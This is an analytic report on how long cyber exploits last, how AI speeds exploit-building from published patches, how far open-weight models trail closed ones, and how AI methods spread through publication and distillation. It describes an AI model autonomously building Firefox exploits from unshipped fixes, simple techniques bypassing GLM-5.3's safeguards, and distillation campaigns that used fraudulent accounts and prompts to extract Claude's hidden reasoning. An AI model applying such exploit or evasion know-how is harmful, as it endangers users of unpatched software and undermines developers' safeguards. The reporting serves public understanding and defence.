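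How long a cyber tool works may depend partly on how visible its effects are and how quickly defenders patch. Victims notice a program that wipes a company's computers right away, while one that quietly copies files may go unnoticed for years. Smeets suggests that this may be why states have used cyberweapons so much less than tools for spying. A tool stops working sooner if defenders patch within a day, and lasts longer if they can't shut down the machines to do it, as in a hospital. Ablon and Bogart call some flaws "immortal" because the product's maker no longer issues updates.

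The evidence on whether the type of flaw affects how long an exploit lasts is weaker. Ablon and Bogart compared exploits by type of flaw, platform and whether the source code was public, and found no statistically significant difference in lifespan. They may have missed a real effect, since they had only 127 exploits and many still worked when the data ended.

Smeets also claims that the short life of cyberweapons favours great powers. A state needs a permanent staff and budget to replace its tools as they expire. To keep 100 working tools with an average life of 6.9 years, it must replace about 14 a year. Ablon and Bogart found that exploits bought from third parties lasted only 1.4 years on average, so a state that kept 100 of those would have to replace about 71 a year. Each tool gives only a short advantage, but a state can hold a long lead by replacing them, and the state with the most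 researchers can keep this up longest.

But a small state may not need such tools. CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, points out that many high-profile attacks have succeeded with exploits that had circulated on the internet for years, and says more than 100 countries are assumed to have military cyber forces. Ablon and Bogart add that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Great powers probably have an edge against well-defended targets that patch promptly, but the short life of zero-days matters much less against other targets.

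Expiry also affects when a state uses a tool. Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, model the choice with two probabilities. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that a tool will still work next year if its owner leaves it alone. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work if its owner uses it now. If *V* is the value of having a working tool next year and *s* is what the owner would gain by using it today, then using it is worth *s* + *SV* and waiting is worth *PV*. The owner should use it when

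*s* > (*P* − *S*)*V*

A tool with an average life of 6.9 years has about an 87 per cent chance of surviving another year if it is not used. If using it cuts that chance to 30 per cent, the owner should wait unless the gain from using it now exceeds 57 per cent of *V*, the value of still having the tool next year. An owner who expects a tool to expire soon has less reason to save it for a crisis.

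Green and Long's trade-off between revealing and concealing also applies to threats, because a rival that learns enough about a tool to be frightened will probably patch the flaw it exploits. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that a state sacrifice one tool in this way to show what else it might be able to do. Only a state with other tools in reserve can accept that loss.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that it should tell Microsoft. It kept the flaw secret because the exploit produced such good intelligence.

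In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. After the NSA learned that its EternalBlue exploit might be among the stolen files, it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, when computers with the patch were already protected.

The EternalBlue exploit kept working after Microsoft issued a patch against it in March 2017, because many computers did not have the patch. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, a worm called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It encrypted their files, demanded a ransom and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. On 27 June, 105 days after the patch, NotPetya used the same exploit, along with other methods that worked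 even on patched computers. It began in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion, and Western governments attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence.

Within about ten weeks of the leak, two rivals of the United States had used EternalBlue in major attacks. They did not have to match the NSA's skill at finding flaws, because anyone who downloaded the tool had a working exploit. Chinese hackers who took designs of American stealth fighters still faced years of engineering. The NSA's advantage had lasted longer than the American atomic monopoly, but after the leak it passed to others almost at once.

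Others may have had some of the NSA's tools before the leak. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group that researchers link to China had used a version of related NSA tools in March 2016, thirteen months before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them after observing an NSA attack. Herr and colleagues found that one of five serious flaws in the leaked files had already been found in use elsewhere and patched, though they warn that five flaws may not be typical of the NSA's stock.

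### What AI changes

AI has made it much quicker to turn a patch into an exploit. In Anthropic's tests, reported in June 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and another 8 from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Axios reports that the slowest of the Windows exploits took about 5.7 hours to build.

Anthropic had restricted access to that model, partly to give defenders a head start. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100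 per cent of simulated attempts.

Epoch AI then tested what GLM-5.3 could do with security fixes that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had published but not yet shipped. Mozilla adds fixes to Firefox's public source code before releasing them to users. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company usually keeps the detailed bug reports private for months because some users update slowly. But anyone can read the changed code. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers gave the model the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and only the information that was public on the day of release. They asked it to look for fixes that users did not yet have and let it work alone.

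In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that an AI model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. For each version, it used about $1,000 of compute to produce a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. RAND's human developers needed a median of 22 days to build an exploit after finding the flaw.

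The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, and about $100,000 more on similar attacks against Chrome, all of which failed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October release, so later attempts should be harder. The results show that a published fix can be enough to start an attack, but not that every fix leads to a working exploit.

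Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates. If developers publish fixes at random times and each goes into the next weekly release, a fix waits three and a half days on average, and five out of seven wait longer than 48 hours. Weekly updates therefore still leave users exposed to an attacker as fast as Epoch's. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. That would help most with browsers, which update themselves, and less with company software that administrators have to test. According to a Google report cited by Digital Today, a Korean news site, attackers used a flaw in one program 20 hours after its disclosure and a flaw in another after less than 10 hours.

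AI also finds unpublished flaws, which threatens anyone holding them in secret. Firefox's chief technology officer said that a single release in April contained fixes for 271 flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview (quoted in Willison 2026). CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Firefox made 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Some of the flaws had been in the code for fifteen years or more. If an intelligence agency had been using any of them, it lost that tool when users updated.

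In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox's developers argue that using AI models to find flaws will favour defenders in the end. An attacker could once spend months of expert work finding a flaw that defenders had missed. If a model can find the same flaw cheaply, defenders can find it too and fix it first. The developers also say they have not seen the model find any flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggests that the supply of flaws is limited. Mozilla has an interest in that conclusion, but the number of fixes supports at least the claim that defenders can use models to find and fix flaws.

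An average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a yearly risk of 1/6.9, or about 0.145. If AI searches by defenders found and fixed half of the remaining flaws every year, they would add a risk of ln 2, or 0.693, and the average life of a secret exploit would fall to 1/(0.145 + 0.693), or about 1.2 years. The figure of one half is invented, but even a much smaller one would shorten the average considerably. At one half, persistence in Axelrod and Iliev's model would fall from 0.87 to 0.43, and an owner with the same 30 per cent chance of keeping the tool after use would act for a gain of 13 per cent of *V* instead of 57 per cent. States might therefore use their tools earlier and for smaller stakes.

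*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) sets out 44 ways in which AI could affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer on whether attackers or defenders will gain overall. Secret exploits will probably last much less than RAND's 6.9 years in software whose makers search it with AI and update it automatically. Leading states will find it harder to keep a private stock, and may find the same flaws as their rivals more often if both use similar models to search the same code. Attackers with modest skills can use each published fix to attack people who have not yet installed it, an advantage that no one state or group holds. Tools against old industrial equipment and other products that no longer receive updates may keep working for as long as those products stay in use.

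## How far behind the best AI models are rival models?

The best open-weight models are roughly two to nine months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through their developers. Most estimates fall between three and seven months. Almost all the leading closed models are American and most of the strongest open-weight ones are Chinese, so these figures are also evidence of how far China trails the United States. That evidence is rough because Chinese companies keep some models closed and some American companies publish weights. Any state with enough chips can download and run the best open-weight model, so it need not be further behind than that model is.

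### Turning test scores into months

An analyst computes a lag by testing the follower's model and then finding the earliest date on which a leader's model had done as well. If the follower's model scores *s*, and *S*(*t*) is the best score that any of the leaders' public models had reached by date *t*, the lag on date *d* is

*L* = *d* − (the earliest *t* at which *S*(*t*) ≥ *s*)

The AI researcher Raschka (2026) made the newest measurement in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the index. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown from 64 to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

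A follower's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model and grows until its next release. If a follower released a better model every three months, each 64 days behind on its release day, it would be about 110 days behind on average.

Two models rarely have the same score, so the analyst also needs a matching rule. Raschka matches the follower to the first closed model that equaled or beat it. Matching it to the closed model just below it gives a longer lag. A third option is to fit a smooth line through the leaders' releases. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, tried all three on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, when the company announced it in July 2026. On preliminary scores from Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 fell between two OpenAI models from February and March. It was 4.4 months behind by Raschka's rule, 5.3 months when matched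 to the model just below it, and 6.1 months on the fitted line.

The choice of index affects the estimated gap more than the matching rule does. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Raschka used the same company's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time, and got 95 days, or about three months. A few of those days are there because Raschka counts from when the model's weights were published, which was after the announcement.

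Small errors in a score can also produce large errors in the estimated lag. In May 2026 Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, a score of 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so the central estimate implies a lag of at least five months. A score at the bottom of the range would put Kimi K2.6 more than eight months behind, because GPT-5 had passed that level in August 2025, while a score at the top would put it ahead of every closed model on Epoch's list at the time. The real uncertainty about the lag is probably smaller, because the ranges for closed models extend upwards by similar amounts, which suggests that the models share much of the error.

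### The main measurements

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one score. To compare models that did not all take the same tests, Epoch assumes that each AI model has a single underlying ability. It also assumes that benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. In October 2025 Epoch found that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average, a gap of about seven points. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months and eight points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by about eight points, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, so four months may be too low.

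The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability separately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it concluded that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from some a data analyst might manage to some that normally need ten years' experience in security. The models also had to attack simulated computer networks without help. Attacking one of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

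The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. In May 2026 CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind and roughly level with GPT-5. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each problem, assuming that the chance of success is

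*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a problem by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek's. On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro would be expected to solve about one in fifteen of the problems that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

| Measured by | Date | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag in months |
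|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average of the best | General | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average of the best since January | General | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Best open-weight models | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
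| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

### GLM-5.2, a worked example

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026, and several organisations tested it within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives two of the lags below, along with Z.ai's own comparison, which covers only coding.

| Evidence | Closed models at a similar level | Their release | Lag in months |
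|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's coding comparison | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 16 April and 28 May 2026 | 0.6 to 2.0 |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 |
| CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 |

The two government institutes agree closely on short hacking tasks. For general ability, the research firm SemiAnalysis found a six-month gap, the same as CAISI. Its paper *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 on the firm's own mix of coding, research and office tasks.

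The lag on The Last Ones is longer because the model has to string many skills together, and failing at any one step ends the attack. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. It treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The seven-month figure is still more relevant to the risk of AI attacking networks alone. The four-month figure better fits a skilled hacker who uses the model for single tasks and takes over when it gets stuck.

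### Leaked questions and easy tests

A model can look better than it is if its developer trains it on the test questions. This can happen by accident, because published questions and answers end up in the web pages used for training. A developer can also train a model on thousands of problems that closely resemble a well-known benchmark. The model's score then rises more than its ability on unfamiliar work.

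Private tests guard against this. CAISI built one called PortBench, whose problems it has not published, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. In CAISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GLM-5.2 by four points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software faults to fix (79 per cent to 75), and by eighteen points on PortBench (60 per cent to 42).

The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model that CAISI tested alongside GLM-5.2, shows that secrecy is only part of the explanation:

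| Benchmark | Problems public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench (attacking Chrome's code engine) | Yes | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | Yes | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Yes | 91.4% | 92.9% |
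| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 97.8% | 95.0% |

ExploitBench is public, yet it shows nearly as large a gap as PortBench. Both benchmarks are hard, and no model is near the top score on either. Both models get almost all of the graduate science and school mathematics questions right, so those questions cannot measure any difference between them. An index that includes many easy tests will therefore make the follower look closer than an index of hard tests would.

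How close Kimi K3 appears to the best models depends heavily on which tests its developer, Moonshot, chose. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and according to scaling01, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch, Kimi K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Clark (2026) suspected in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned the model to well-known benchmarks at some expense to its general ability. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but the FrontierMath result is consistent with his suspicion.

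Private tests can have the opposite bias. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the American ones through commercial cloud services, so it sent its questions to outside servers only when testing American models. If a company had trained on those questions, the measured lag would be too long. There is no evidence that any company did, and PortBench was only one of CAISI's nine tests.

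### Is eight months too long?

DeepSeek's own results imply a much shorter lag than CAISI's do. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

A critic could object that CAISI's overall result depends heavily on three benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, by one to five points, and trailed by one point on graduate science and five on SWE-Bench Verified. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. CAISI weighted each field equally, and each benchmark equally within its field. On the nine benchmarks it lists, CTF-Archive and ARC-AGI-2 would each carry a fifth of the total, because each is alone in its field, and PortBench a tenth. Together the three would carry half the weight, compared with a third if every benchmark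 counted equally. CAISI also estimated the CTF-Archive score from only some of the problems.

CAISI also capped how much text each model could process per problem, which could penalise a model that reasons at length. But the same cap applied to every model, and someone paying for the work would care if one model needed more text than another.

CAISI may also be biased, because its parent, the Commerce Department, runs the export controls meant to keep advanced chips from China, and a long Chinese lag makes those controls look effective. Chinese state media have the opposite interest. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Raschka's figures put the best open-weight model 8 per cent below the best closed one in December. Such percentages mean little, because they depend on where the scale starts. Epoch,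 for example, sets GPT-5 at 150 on its scale, and setting it at 50 would make every percentage gap larger without any change in the models.

CAISI's estimate of eight months is still fairly well supported. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on graduate science, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks. But on The Last Ones, the model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even at release. That implies a lag of more than seven months. Eight months therefore looks reasonable for hard and unfamiliar work but too long for the average task. DeepSeek's figure of two months looks too short for either, unless the work closely resembles the public tests.

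It is also a figure for one model at one date. Two months later, CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind.

### The distance to the best current model

A lag measures how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability, but not how much the leader has improved since. AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in June came from comparing it with models from February 2026. Most of the progress in those four months came in April, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

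The clearest evidence on the size of the gap is UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from July:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that finished The Last Ones, out of 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| ExploitBench tasks with a complete exploit, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

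A complete exploit here lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The overall ExploitBench score also includes credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 in this round. The institutes called the results preliminary. They had also limited each attempt on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, so Kimi K3 might have got further with more. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private security firm Irregular, similarly reports a clear improvement over GLM-5.2 but no verified solution on the hardest set of problems.

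That difference in kind did not last long. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, four to five months later, in August. Fasano and colleagues found in September that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3, which would put it level with the best models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The two findings are compatible, because a model can acquire a particular skill while still scoring lower on average. For defenders, the date attackers first get the skill may matter more.

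A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the leader is ahead by *G* points and gains *a* points a year, while the follower gains *b*. The usual, backward-looking lag is *G*/*a* years and the forward-looking lag is *G*/*b*, which is longer if the follower is slower. In July, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on Epoch's index and expected it to reach Claude Mythos Preview's estimated level in March 2027, eleven months after that model's announcement, with a range from December 2026 to June 2027. By 4 November, seven months after the same announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Claude Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used. Claude Fable 5 is close to Claude Mythos Preview in scaling01's estimates. The two indexes differ, so this does not refute the forecast, but it suggests that eleven months was too long.

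These comparisons also omit price. At advertised prices, one attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that ratio, a user could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5, but the extra attempts help only on tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro can sometimes solve.

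The government tests also used closed models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, whereas the public versions refuse many requests for help with hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it set. For an attacker without special access, the best open-weight model may therefore be closer to the best available tool than the lag suggests.

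### Models that outsiders cannot test

Release dates give the wrong lag if one side holds back its finished models longer than the other. If the leader held its model for *h* days and the follower held its own for *k* days, the lag between the two companies' actually having the ability is

*L* + *h* − *k*

Such delays can be longer than the lag. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and estimate 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic waited 114 days after training to release Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot waited 30 days to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, the true lag in November was 148 days instead of 64. Both waiting times are assumptions, because neither company has published them.

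scaling01 suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because the law on releasing them was unclear, and that Kimi K3 looked close for that reason. The sequel fits this suspicion, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 about seven weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. But the company could also simply have finished the model in those weeks. For as long as companies delay release, public tests will understate the lead that the leading companies, and any government they supply, hold over everyone else.

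### Is the lag shrinking?

The lag was much longer in the early 2020s. OpenAI described GPT-3, the first very large language model to attract wide attention, in May 2020. Meta built a model of the same size that performed about as well, OPT-175B, and released it in May 2022, though only to researchers who applied for the full version. For later years, Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models needed to match the first closed model of each new stage of AI:

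| First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 17 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 (updated), May 2025 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 |

They conclude that the gap halves each time. Three cases are too few to establish such a law, and each gap depends on the choice of models and tests. The last gap would be six months if that stage started with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their own tests. The first would be about 20 months if GPT-3.5 were dated from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

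Raschka's figures show no such halving. On release day, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind (July 2024), DeepSeek R1 was 130 (January 2025), Kimi K3 was 95 (July 2026), and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 (November 2026). The two sources also disagree about which version of DeepSeek R1 matched o1-preview. On Raschka's index the original did, after 130 days, while Cloutier and colleagues found that only the May 2025 version did.

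The lag in general ability fell from about two years to a few months between 2022 and 2024 and has since moved up and down without a clear trend. Epoch's average rose from three months to four. Some rival releases improve little on earlier models. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Timing also affects the estimates, since a lag measured just before a strong open-weight release can be months longer than one measured just after.

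Hacking ability is the only area where a single organisation, using its own tests, has found that the gap clearly narrowed, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch's later figure of 6–7 months comes from different tests and a different model, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

The lag could still grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could slip to as much as nine months behind because of export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Even if the lag in months stays the same, the difference in ability can widen when the leading models improve faster.

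## How do AI methods and model weights spread, and what slows them?

A new AI method usually reaches rival companies within months, even when its inventor reveals very little about it. Model weights spread only when somebody releases, leaks or steals them, but they can then spread worldwide within days. Advanced chips are much harder to get than methods or weights, and a follower needs them to run a copied model for many users and to train a better one.

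### Publication and new jobs

AI companies once published most of their methods. In June 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's large language models. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it in June 2018, four months before Google released BERT, its best-known early transformer language model. Anyone with programming skill and a modest number of chips could use the paper, so Google gained no lasting advantage over them.

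The leading companies have since become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture and training data, citing competition as well as safety. Chinese developers now often publish more than the leading American companies, which can also read their papers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that copying helps a company with few chips less than one might expect, because copying goes in both directions.

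Researchers also take methods with them when they change employers, and California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining competitors. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in April 2023. In September it released a model that beat a Meta model almost twice its size on standard tests. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist.

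Researchers who move between companies know which experiments failed, which papers rarely mention. But one person knows only part of what a large company has learned. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), two Chinese developers, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so knowledge from other companies has not removed the need to experiment. Higher pay also draws researchers towards the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

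### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, a type that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that accuracy kept rising with more training and more computing time per answer. It did not explain the details, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead.

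Rivals therefore knew that the idea worked but not how to implement it. One way to follow was to train a model on o1's answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a Shanghai Jiao Tong University paper dated November 2024, two months after the preview. The researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They warned that developers who relied too much on this method would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

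DeepSeek worked out its own recipe. It let the public try an early version on 20 November 2024, and on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's preview, it released DeepSeek-R1 with its weights and a paper explaining the method. The model gets a problem with a checkable answer and writes several solutions. A program marks each one, and solution *i* receives the score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*)/*s*

where *r*ᵢ is its mark, *m* is the average mark in the group and *s* is the standard deviation. If one solution in four is right, the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the right solution scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring solutions more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. An experimental version that learned to reason only in this way went from 16 to 71 per cent on a hard American school mathematics contest.

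DeepSeek had published this scoring method in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI showed o1, and it finished the model R1 was built on that December. As with Britain's 10-centimetre radar, the response came quickly because much of the work was already done. DeepSeek may also have used less computation. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

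Whether DeepSeek also copied from OpenAI is disputed. OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1 appeared, according to Taipei Times (2026). When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper in September 2025, the company denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but said the underlying model had learned from web pages that might contain some of their output. Since OpenAI hid o1's reasoning steps, DeepSeek could not simply have copied them. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) also attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning.

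Moonshot AI released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. Its paper described a similarly simple recipe, without several complicated techniques that many outsiders had expected o1 to need. Neither company could have copied the other's finished method, so this is close to independent rediscovery, although both knew that OpenAI had succeeded. Anthropic is rumoured to have reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and Epoch AI finds the rumour plausible.

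Knowing that something is possible also helped researchers in biology. In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes very accurately, but it described the design only in outline. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.

### How distillation works

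A language model produces text one token at a time, choosing each from a list of possible tokens with a probability for each. In distillation as researchers first defined it, the student model learns from the teacher's whole list. If the teacher gives token *i* the probability *pᵢ* and the student gives it *qᵢ*, training reduces

−Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*

which is smallest when the two lists match. A company can do this with its own models or with open-weight ones. An outside customer of a closed model usually sees only the token that the model chose, so each answer carries much less information and the student needs more of them. Most people now use the word for this weaker version too.

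When a developer distils another company's model, the questions it asks matter as much as the number of answers it collects. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek asked its Claude models to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. This would partly get round a developer's decision to hide that reasoning. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers so that its grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

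### Accusations and replies

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations on 23 February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. They bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic traced the accounts through technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

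Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had sent a US House committee a memo that, according to Taipei Times, accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to get past OpenAI's defences. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges.

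Epoch AI uses a rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which gives these totals:

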